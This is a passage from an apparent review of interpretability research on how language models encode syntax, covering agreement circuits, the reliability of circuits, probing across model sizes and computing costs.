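Arora and colleagues attributed much of the gap between features and neurons to the choice of coordinates. Inside an MLP, the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which favors individually meaningful neurons during training. A matrix then mixes all the neurons into the layer's output. A single active neuron can change nearly every coordinate of that output, so capturing its effect may take hundreds of output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the neurons before this mixing step made agreement circuits about 100 times smaller.

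Arora and colleagues also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had already compared the two methods on agreement tasks, using SAE features in Pythia-70M, and found the resulting circuits about equally faithful. RelP therefore mainly saves time when the circuits are built from features, but Arora and colleagues found that it also gives better circuits when they are built from neurons.

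RelP needs one more correction for Llama and Gemma than for Pythia. Each neuron in Llama and Gemma multiplies two weighted sums of the input, *a* and *b*. When RelP holds the gate fixed, the neuron's value is *h* = *s* · *a* · *b*, where *s* is constant. Because *a* and *b* both grow in proportion to the input, multiplying the input by the gradient gives 2*h* instead of *h*. Without a correction, the apparent importance of a signal would double each time it passed through such a layer, so RelP halves the gradient there.

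With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on the same four sentence types. Keeping only these neurons preserved the preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed it. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position in the sentence.

This figure isn't directly comparable to the 100 nodes in Pythia-70M, because Llama 3.1 8B is more than 100 times larger and Arora and colleagues ablated only MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept working. The 200 neurons are therefore a short list of the neurons involved in a mechanism that also includes attention heads, as in Pythia-1b.

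Results for Gemma 2 2B, the only model in the study with fewer than 3 billion parameters, support the same conclusion. Circuits built from neurons came close to those built from the SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published collection. Dictionaries of about 65,000 features did not produce smaller circuits than dictionaries of about 16,000.

The connections between neurons are much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness just above 80 per cent, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

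Even a short list of important neurons can include some that are hard to interpret. For "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers and track whether the noun is singular or plural, while those at "cars" are in the last layers and track whether the verb is singular or plural. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, for instance, responds to plural nouns in several languages. But other high-ranking neurons have automatically generated descriptions with no obvious link to agreement, such as uses of the word "Times". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

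### Whether finding syntax still requires dictionaries

Yao and colleagues found a circuit for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1b without using a feature dictionary, and the results for Llama and Gemma suggest that this is not specific to Pythia. Working with neurons also avoids error terms and the need to train SAEs, which is a particular burden in studies of learning because every checkpoint may need its own set.

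Dictionaries can also mislead through what researchers call absorption. A feature that seems to stand for plural nouns may stay at zero on "keys" because a more specific feature for "keys" already represents the plural. Someone who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not encoded the plural there.

The case for dictionaries is stronger outside the MLP. The model applies no nonlinear function to single coordinates of the residual stream or of an attention head's output, so there is no special reason to expect those coordinates to be meaningful. For example, Yao and colleagues had to use pairs of singular and plural sentences to find the direction that encodes grammatical number in Pythia-1b's main agreement head, a method that requires knowing what to look for. An SAE can find candidate directions without labels, and Marks and colleagues also built circuits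 for thousands of behaviours identified by a clustering algorithm.

Features can also make a model easier to edit. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender alone was enough to predict the profession. They removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, while a method that removed neurons instead reached 75.5 per cent. They counted output coordinates as neurons, so the gap might be smaller with neurons taken before the mixing step.

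### Circuits for semantic roles

Agreement is a narrow test, since the model only has to choose between two verb forms. Aljaafari and colleagues looked for circuits behind eight semantic roles, such as goal, instrument, beneficiary and time, in Pythia 14M, 410M and 1B and in Llama 3.2 1B. In a typical pair of prompts, "The courier delivered the package to the" should continue with a goal such as "office", and "The courier delivered the package with the" should continue with an instrument such as "truck". They kept only pairs for which the model's top prediction was right on both prompts, which left at least 450 pairs for most roles.

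Each node in these circuits is a whole attention head or MLP layer. To score a connection, Aljaafari and colleagues multiplied the difference in the sender's output between the two prompts by the receiver's average gradient over five steps. They kept the 200 highest-scoring connections. In Pythia-1b, the top 20 nodes accounted for 90 to 92 per cent of the total score for the four roles the paper describes in most detail. In the other models, the range was 83 to 99 per cent.

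These percentages are weak evidence that role information sits in a small part of the network. The Pythia-1b circuits contain only 31 to 36 nodes, so 20 nodes would hold 56 to 65 per cent even if all the scores were equal. The nodes are also large. In the simplified diagrams for Pythia-1b, each role has 18 to 22 nodes, of which 2 to 7 are attention heads. Almost all the others must be MLP layers, and the model has only 16 of these, with 8,192 neurons each, so most of its MLP layers take part in every role circuit. The results do show that a few of the 128 heads matter much more than the rest. They do not contradict Griffiths and Musolesi, who inferred from ablating single neurons that larger models spread roles more widely.

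The task also probably does not require the model to work out who did what. One of the example prompts is "The driver sent the wall about the", with "plan" as the expected answer. The sentence makes no sense, so the model could hardly infer the answer from the event it describes, but it could predict an abstract noun from "about the". Rewording the prompts for location and instrument barely changed the results, which suggests that they do not depend on one exact phrase. But the eight roles do not include the agent or the patient, so a model could pass every test without knowing who did what.

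Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the circuits emerge gradually during training. Part of their evidence is that a statistical search for a turning point gave very wide intervals, such as step 128 to step 114,000 for the time role. Such wide intervals fit gradual change, but also a sudden change obscured by noisy data. By their measure, the instrument circuit in Pythia-1b becomes important at step 32 of 143,000, which is surprisingly early because at step 512 the same model still prefers singular verbs regardless of the subject.

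### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search completely. It has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many parts of the network computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and a single part could have several valid interpretations as a set of logical steps.

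Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, as distributed alignment search does, by starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for each in more than one place. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how the network reaches its answer. A system can compute XOR as "*p* or *q*, but not both" or as "*p* without *q*, or *q* without *p*", and an explanation should distinguish between such methods.

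XOR has only four possible inputs, which gives a wrong explanation few chances to fail. The problem might be milder in language models, whose inputs vary far more. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their main task was copying. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten distracting words, then reads the first five again and has to predict the target.

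They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common words, and added a mixed condition. The task is the same in every band, so different circuits don't necessarily use different methods. For each condition, they drew three sets of examples and searched for a circuit with each set, which gave 75 circuits in total. They searched with ACDC, which goes through the connections between heads and MLP layers and removes those that barely affect the output.

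The circuits differed a great deal. The table gives the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number found in either one, in percent. It also gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, when Makou and colleagues took the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
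|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 80 | 76 | 12 | 10 |
| Pythia-160M | 59 | 56 | 30 | 28 |
| Pythia-410M | 45 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| Pythia-1B | 48 | 47 | 51 | 49 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 39 | 37 | 76 | 73 |

In Pythia-1B, two searches on the same kind of words share less than half of the connections they find, and searching on different kinds of words changes the overlap little further. The connections that seem specific to rare words help almost as much with common ones, while the same number of random connections adds at most 3 points. When Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position with one from a prompt in another band, the models above 70 million parameters gave that prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time.

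Tests like these might be unable to detect different mechanisms. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for circuits found by repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

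A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model. Only Pythia-410M did reliably better, by 1.9 points, on the band its circuit came from. Makou and colleagues did not swap activations in this experiment, so the evidence that the circuits share one mechanism is weaker for agreement than for copying.

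### What a circuit diagram can support

When a circuit passes faithfulness and ablation tests, that is evidence that its components are enough to produce the behaviour on this kind of input, and that the model does badly without them. Another set of components might do as well. Repeating the search helps to separate stable parts of the circuit from accidental ones. In Pythia-1B, 59 per cent of the connections shared by all conditions turned up in all three searches, compared with 1 per cent of those found in only one condition.

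The connections in a diagram need to be tested separately from its components. Researchers often keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those that are not in the diagram. For the connections common to all conditions in Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections. A diagram could score well on the looser test even if most of its connections were wrong.

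Differences between two circuit diagrams are weak evidence of different mechanisms unless the circuits also fail on each other's tasks. Aljaafari and colleagues found little overlap between circuits for different semantic roles and concluded that the model handles the roles separately. They could test this by running the instrument circuit on prompts about location. Across models, they found that the most important connections overlapped by only 11 to 17 per cent, which they attribute to different wiring. Some of that difference may come from the search itself, given how much the results of repeated searches vary within one model.

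The overlap between nodes, 24 to 51 per cent, is just as hard to interpret. The definitions imply that the comparison matched components by layer and number. If so, two lists of 30 nodes that shared only 16 MLP layers would have an overlap of 36 per cent.

Makou and colleagues studied connections between whole heads and MLP layers, so it remains open whether circuits of features or single neurons vary as much. A direct test would be to repeat the searches in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B on several samples of sentences and evaluate each circuit on the other samples.

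## What changes between small and large models

Probes for binding do much better in Pythia-1B than in Pythia-410M, and removing agent neurons hurts the smallest Pythia and GPT-2 models more than larger ones. Size alone may not explain such differences, because larger models also tend to have more layers and wider vectors, and often different training data, and each of these can change a result. There is fairly good evidence that grammaticality becomes easier to decode as models grow, but much weaker evidence that larger models also work differently inside.

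### What a fair comparison needs

Small and large models should be compared within one family that shares training data. The Pythia models meet this condition by design. Pythia-1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B do not, because they differ in training text, tokenizer and type of attention. Even models with the same family name may not give a clean comparison. Llama 3.2 1B was pruned from a larger Llama model, so the two may be more alike than models trained separately would be.

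Researchers need to compare layers in small and large models by relative depth rather than layer number. Relative depth is still only a convention, because two models may perform the same computation at different relative depths. Researchers can avoid assuming that these depths match by choosing each model's best layer on data not used for the comparison.

Width affects probe results because a linear probe has one weight for every number in the vector, or 512 in Pythia-70M and 2,048 in Pythia-1B. If it also has a threshold, it can fit any labels on 513 vectors from the first model and 2,049 from the second, as long as the vectors have no special alignment. With 1,500 training words, a probe could therefore memorise random labels perfectly in Pythia-1B but almost certainly not in Pythia-70M. A control task reveals some of this advantage. A more direct remedy is to give both probes the same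 number of inputs, such as the first 500 principal components of each model's vectors, although this may discard more of what the larger model encodes.

The number of labelled examples also interacts with size. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labels. One task was to tell true statements, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", from false ones with a different answer swapped in. The error E is the chance that the probe ranks a random false statement above a random true one, so guessing gives 0.5. With N for the number of parameters in billions and D for the number of labels, the results roughly follow

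F = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

E = F + (0.5 − F) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

F is the error that remains however many labels the probe gets, and the last fraction is the share of the distance from 0.5 to F that it has not yet covered. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the formula gives these errors:

| Labels | 1 billion | 7 billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
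| 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Model size appears to hardly matter with 32 labels but to have a large effect with 1,000. The formula's predictions differ from the measured errors by about 0.03 on average and 0.115 at most, so they are only a guide. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the number of labels needed to get halfway to F fell from 8,200 in the smallest model to 240 in the largest. Width may account for part of this drop, because the probes read every layer and so have more inputs in larger models. At 7 billion parameters, they have 100,352 weights.

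### Grammaticality in 25 models

Li and Kim made the broadest comparison of sizes, covering 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They used a probe to look for a single direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in general. They fitted the probe to examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook and tested it on BLiMP, so it could not succeed by learning BLiMP's templates.

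For each sentence, Li and Kim took the final layer's vector at the closing punctuation mark and subtracted the average vector for that mark. The probe is again the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. They fitted it 100 times on random samples of 1,600 sentences, then did the same with shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful on one of BLiMP's 67 sets if its accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels and the gap was at least 5 percentage points.

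Pythia-14M succeeds on 9 of the 67 BLiMP sets (13.4 per cent), and Qwen3-14B on 63 (94.0 per cent). Every other model, including Pythia-1B, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, succeeds on at least 27. Li and Kim describe Llama 3.2 1B as a moderate performer among the 25 models tested. Models of about a billion parameters therefore encode a general difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but it doesn't cover every phenomenon in BLiMP.

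However, a probe can count as successful without being very accurate. In five of the strongest models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, successful probes classify only about 67 per cent of English sentences correctly.

Probes also catch up with sentence probability as models grow. Li and Kim compared how often the grammatical sentence in a pair got the higher probe score with how often it got the higher probability. Across models, the probe's accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of probability to 6.9 points above it. The probe was far behind in small models and sometimes ahead in large ones, and the difference (probe accuracy minus probability accuracy) had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

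The direction also becomes more general as models get larger. In a second experiment, Li and Kim fitted a probe to each of 40 BLiMP sets and tested it on all 40. The success rate across the 1,600 combinations was 7.8 per cent in Pythia-14M and 94.4 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, and parameter count accounted for 59 per cent of the variation between models. Leaving out tests where both sets covered the same phenomenon lowered the rate by only about 2 percentage points on average. Probes were still more accurate on the phenomenon they were fitted to, especially in small and medium-sized models.

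A probe might succeed by detecting improbable sentences instead of ungrammatical ones. Li and Kim tested this by fitting probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which reverses the usual relationship between probability and grammaticality. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and nearly all the probes that had succeeded before still did, except in the smallest models. Removing directions linked to plausibility, truth and similar properties also hurt the probes most in small models. It is therefore less clear that probes in small models detect grammaticality.

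It is less clear how much of the trend comes from size itself, because the correlations pool five model families. Pythia-14M, for example, differs from Qwen3-14B in training data and architecture as well as size. Analyzing the nine Pythia models separately would be a fairer test of the effect of size. The choice of layer may also matter, because the final layer prepares the next-token prediction and may encode grammaticality less clearly than earlier layers.

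Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes to tell ordinary English text from ungrammatical versions made by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. For each model, they used the layer that did best on held-out examples of the same kind, usually a middle layer. Their probes generally beat sentence probability on English grammar tests, while probability was better at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. The deficit that Li and Kim found in smaller models may therefore come partly from reading the final layer. But the smallest model that Wang and colleagues tested has about a billion parameters, so their results don't settle the question for anything smaller.

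The English-trained probes were also tested on Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, with a smaller and a larger model from each of two families. The score is the chance that a random acceptable sentence ranks above a random unacceptable one. The table shows the average across the six languages.

| Model | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.56 | 0.60 |
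| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.58 | 0.71 |

In both families, the probe improves more than probability does from the smaller to the larger model, which agrees with the trend across the 25 models. The gain need not reflect better grammar, because a larger model may represent other languages more like it represents English. The probe's advantage also depends on the test, since probability beat the probe on Dutch minimal pairs in all four models.

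Wang and colleagues also found that probes still worked well on BLiMP when restricted to 0.01 per cent of the activations from all layers, or roughly ten numbers. Researchers could therefore compare models of different sizes using probes with equally few inputs, which would remove the advantage wider models get from supplying more inputs.

### Syntax and meaning at 7 and 671 billion parameters

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* tests much larger models, mainly DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It uses about 2,000 short English sentences, each with a paraphrase, translations into six languages, and "twins" that have the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning. For example, "We can barely see the stars" is a twin of "We must carefully observe the rules".

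Averaging the vectors of a sentence's twins should cancel out their meanings and keep the syntax they share. Averaging the translations should do the opposite. For each average S, the study removes the direction of S from the original sentence's vector, as Lasri and colleagues did with the direction for grammatical number in BERT. This removes only as much of S as the vector contains. Subtracting S itself would be simpler, but if a sentence and its paraphrase contain little of S, subtracting it from both gives them a new direction in common and makes them look more similar than they are.

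The study measures similarity by finding each sentence's nearest neighbour in one set and checking how close the matching sentences are in the other. Unrelated sets score 0 and perfectly matched sets score 1. When the vectors of a sentence's last six tokens are joined end to end, twins score above 0.7 in every layer of DeepSeek-V3. Paraphrases score low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and their scores drop again only at the last layer.

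Removing the syntax average makes twins much less similar, and removing the meaning average does the same to paraphrases. Removing averages taken from unrelated sentences has a smaller effect. But the two kinds of information are only partly separable. Removing the meaning average hardly affects the similarity of twins, while removing the syntax average makes paraphrases less similar, perhaps because it also removes information about which noun fills which role.

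The same patterns recur in Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B. The next table shows how often a linear probe picked the right word-class sequence from 96 candidates, and how often a sentence's true paraphrase was among its three closest matches. All figures are percentages from the best layer.

| Model | Probe: intact | Syntax removed | Meaning removed | Paraphrase: intact | Syntax removed | Meaning removed |
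|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 82 | 1 | 82 | 91 | 92 | 66 |
| Gemma3-12B | 86 | 1 | 86 | 55 | 64 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85 | 10 | 85 | 85 | 90 | 66 |

Probe accuracy on intact sentences is almost the same in the three models, although DeepSeek-V3 has nearly a hundred times as many parameters as Qwen2-7B. Paraphrase matching varies more, but the differences don't follow model size. The peak for meaning comes much earlier in the layers of Gemma3-12B than in those of the other two models, and a large dip follows it.

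The probe's accuracy dropped to 1 per cent, about what guessing among 96 sequences would give. The study trained the probe on intact sentences and tested it on altered ones, so the drop shows only that this probe relied on what was removed. A probe trained on the altered vectors might still find the sequence. The removal could even help such a probe, because the missing direction differs from one sequence to the next.

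Removing syntax also slightly improves paraphrase matching in all three models, even though it lowers the neighbour-based similarity of paraphrases. This is probably because sentences with the same structure can push the true paraphrase out of the top three matches, and removing that shared structure makes them less similar. The claim that meaning depends on syntax more than syntax depends on meaning is therefore sensitive to the choice of measure.

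The study tested no model near 1 billion parameters. Its closest evidence is from Pythia-6.9B. Very early in that model's training, the syntax average accounts for up to about half of the squared length of the sentence vectors, while the share of the meaning average grows later. The layer pattern is stable from 7 billion parameters upwards, which is a reason to look for it in Pythia-1B, but it may not hold at that size.

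### Circuits from one size to the next

Circuits allow a more detailed comparison, because two models can encode the same property but use it differently. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits throughout training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks, including subject–verb agreement and completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the receiver's name. Each circuit had to preserve at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

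Researchers traced the models' method in detail only for the task with names. In Pythia-160M, some heads detect the repeated name ("John"), others use this signal to steer attention away from it, and a last group, the name-copying heads, promotes the remaining name. The larger models followed the same main steps with small differences. For example, Pythia-160M lacked one type of repeated-word detection head found in the other models. The name-copying heads appeared at a similar point in models of every size, after 2 to 8 billion training tokens.

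This is good evidence that a method found in a small model can carry over to a larger one of the same family. But Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and models of nearly all sizes ended up performing about equally well. A harder task would leave more room for models of different sizes to use different methods.

The paper also reports that larger models have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.72 for agreement and for names, 0.6 for gendered pronouns and 0.9 for comparing years. Only the correlation for comparing years is significant at the 5 per cent level, because Pythia has only six sizes in this range and a correlation across six points has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant.

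The circuit components counted here are attention heads and whole MLP layers, and their total number doesn't rise steadily with parameter count. Pythia-160M has 156 of them and Pythia-1B has 144, because the larger model has fewer heads. A circuit of 50 components would be about a third of either model, even though Pythia-1B has six times as many parameters.

Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models had more stable circuits from one checkpoint to the next. This does not necessarily contradict Makou and colleagues' finding that repeated searches agree less in larger Pythia models. Tigges and colleagues compared components across checkpoints, using a small set of examples for each task, whereas Makou and colleagues compared the connections in circuits found with different examples. A search could keep choosing the same heads even if the connections between them depend heavily on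 the examples.

If circuits really do carry over, a researcher might find one in a small model and use it to predict the important components of a larger one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They first gave each head and MLP layer in the small model an importance score, and then multiplied the list of scores *s* by a matrix W to get predicted scores for the large model:

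*ŝ* = *s*W

For the mapping from Llama 3 1B to 3B, the matrix W has 528 rows, one for each component of the 1B model, and 700 columns, one for each component of the 3B model. During training, the 3B model was run on an altered prompt, and each of its components was restored towards its normal activation, more strongly if its predicted score was higher. W was adjusted until the model's output matched its normal output, with a penalty for restoring too much.

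The paper's measure of success is how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, averaged over all circuit sizes. The next table gives this score for a multiple-choice task, using the best training setting. "Direct" means scoring the large model's own components with the same method. The last column shows how much of the gap between the random and direct results the transferred circuit closes.

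| From → to | Random | Transferred | Direct | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama 3 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Transfer from the 1B to the 3B model looks successful largely because the baseline, direct scoring, is weak. Direct scoring does less than half as well in the 3B model as in the 8B model, and in the 3B model it does no better than chance on the two arithmetic tasks. The transferred circuits score about 0.5 on arithmetic, well above chance, even when Shao and colleagues trained W only on other tasks. Shuffling the small model's scores made the predictions worse on every task, so the scores contribute information.

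Llama is also an unusually favourable case, since its models share an ancestor and their components may correspond for that reason alone. On Qwen2.5 the method barely beats chance, even between models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Matching layers by relative depth alone, without learning W, does no better than random. None of the six tasks tests syntax, so it is unknown whether the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B would help find the one in Pythia-2.8B.

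### Attention design and parameter count

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that attention head design affects circuits more than parameter count does. In Pythia, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which heads have their own queries but several share the same keys and values. Each layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B has 12 query heads and two sets of keys and values, so six heads share each set.

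Venkatesh compared three models from each family on naming the receiver, continuing a repeated sequence and recalling facts. For each task, Venkatesh counted how many attention heads had to be removed, one after another, before performance fell by 80 per cent. The table's results for facts include only those that all three models in the family recall correctly.

| Model | Names | Repetition | Facts |
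|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The contrast between families is large, and neither family shows a consistent trend with size. But comparing six models from two families can't isolate the effect of attention design. As Venkatesh acknowledges, Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. The factual prompts also differed, with sentences to complete for Pythia and questions to answer for Qwen2.5. A proper test would compare matched models trained with and without shared keys and values.

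The counts may not be comparable. Venkatesh points out that removing one shared set of values disrupts every head that uses it. If each removal in Qwen2.5 1.5B works this way, six removals could affect up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 that had to be removed in Pythia-1.4B.

There is also a simpler explanation for the single "bottleneck" head. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Every later layer builds on that layer's output, so setting the head's values to zero could disrupt the model's processing of any text. The control removed a random head from a middle layer, which doesn't address this possibility. A better test would be to remove the first-layer head and check the model's performance on an unrelated task.

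The paper's results table gives one as the number of removals needed to disrupt factual recall in Qwen2.5 0.5B, but the text gives eight. The claim of a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters relies partly on that number. The evidence for a change in location is stronger, because removing all the attention heads in the first layer lowers factual accuracy by 36 per cent in the smallest model and by more than 90 per cent in the other two.

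### Language and memorised facts

A small model might handle language nearly as well as a large one and fall behind mainly in factual knowledge. Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, tested this idea on 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. They measured the models' answers and probabilities, not their activations. Their language score combines BLiMP with tests of word sense, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Their score for memorised facts comes from two sets of questions that the models answer without a source text.

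Straight-line fits against the logarithm of model size explained 81 per cent of the variation in factual scores and about 50 per cent in language scores. The slope was 0.059 for facts and 0.029 for language. If these are natural logarithms, as the scores suggest, a model ten times larger would score about 14 points higher out of 100 on facts and 7 points higher on language.

The difference in slopes is partly due to the scales. Most of the language tests offer two choices, so a model that guesses would score close to 0.5. Rescaling the scores so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1 would raise the language slope to about 0.055. The factual slope would rise less, because one of its two tests has open-ended questions, where guessing scores close to 0. Rescaling doesn't change the percentage of variation that size explains, so size still predicts factual scores better than language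 scores.

Some models of about a billion parameters do better on language tests than much larger ones. OLMo 2 1B scores 0.65 and Qwen2.5 1.5B scores 0.67, compared with 0.61 for Gemma 2 9B, so training choices can evidently outweigh a large difference in size on these tests. On facts, Gemma does better, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.32 for OLMo and 0.34 for Qwen.

Within single families, the picture is less tidy:

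| Model | Language | Memorised facts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.77 | 0.43 |

In OLMo 2, the language score levels off at 13 billion parameters while the factual score keeps rising. But in Qwen2.5, the language score rises by 0.08 from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the factual score by only 0.03. The overall regression combines families that behave differently, so it can't support a general rule that language stops improving early.

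The language score may also underestimate what small models represent. All of its tests except BLiMP pose a task in a prompt, and a model can fail by misunderstanding the task. He et al. found this kind of gap between probing and prompting results in models with about 7 billion parameters. If small models are worse at following prompts, some of their apparent deficit in language is a deficit in following instructions.

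## How computing costs decide which models and layers are studied

Most comparisons between small and large models include no models close in size to the largest open ones, and the most detailed agreement circuit comes from a model with 1 billion parameters. Computing costs are a large part of the reason. They also influence less noticeable choices, such as which layers a study covers and how many times it repeats a measurement.

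### Storage and memory

The space needed to save the residual stream is

bytes = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

Storing the residual stream at every layer for a million tokens, at two bytes per number, takes about 66 GB for Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. That amount fits on a laptop. The same text takes about 1.3 TB for a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B. Storing the MLP neuron activations as well would add 262 GB for Pythia-1b, because each layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

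Many probing studies need much less space because they save activations only for the labelled words. The activations for the 54,816 English words that Li and Subramani used take up less than 5 GB in Qwen2.5 1.5B, even with every layer saved.

Weights grow faster than activations as models get larger. Leaving out the token tables, a standard model has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, which gives 0.8 billion for Pythia-1b and 64 billion for the larger model. The larger model therefore has 80 times as many weights, while its activations are 20 times as large. At two bytes per parameter, the complete models take up about 2 GB and 140 GB. Almost any graphics card can hold the first, while the second needs at least two cards with 80 GB each. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes 70 billion parameters as about the limit for laboratories with such cards.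 A model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 TB of memory, spread over several machines.

Training a model takes even more memory. Each parameter needs a gradient, which doubles the 2 GB or 140 GB, and Adam, the usual training method, stores two more numbers per parameter. Attribution methods avoid most of this because they need gradients for the activations, not for the weights. But they must store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

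Splitting a model over several cards also causes software problems. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods for reading and steering activations have remained largely incompatible with realistic use of models above 10 billion parameters on several cards, and presents a system meant to fix this.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 studied models that score below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25 per cent. Better open models were available, and they attribute part of the gap between those models and the ones studied to engineering and infrastructure obstacles. Some researchers may have preferred small models, though, so it is hard to tell from the survey how much these obstacles hold researchers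 back.

### The price of each method

A linear probe needs one run of the model over each example, and fitting the probe adds little computation. For a property with only a few possible labels, ridge regression on 50,000 labelled words across all 16 layers of Pythia-1b takes less than a tenth of the arithmetic needed to run the model on those words. Li and Subramani could therefore fit two kinds of probe for each of two properties, plus a control for each probe. That makes eight classifiers per layer, or 224 for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B.

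Probes trained by gradient descent are slower. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate structural probe for every layer, each with up to 300 passes through 39,831 sentences. For their largest models, with about 8 billion parameters, probe training could take up to four days on a single graphics card.

Activation patching needs a forward pass on each of the two inputs and then another for every component. Gradient attribution scores all the components together. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so one of each takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. The table applies these estimates to Pythia-1b and 400 sentence pairs, the number Yao and colleagues used to find their circuit. The patching rows leave out the two initial forward passes.

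| Method | Runs per pair | Runs for 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes on every layer, one sentence of each pair | 1 | 400 |
| Gradient attribution | about 3 | 1,200 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | about 30 | 12,000 |
| Patching every head and MLP layer | 144 | 57,600 |
| Patching every connection between them | 10,009 | 4 million |
| Patching every neuron at one position | 131,072 | 52 million |

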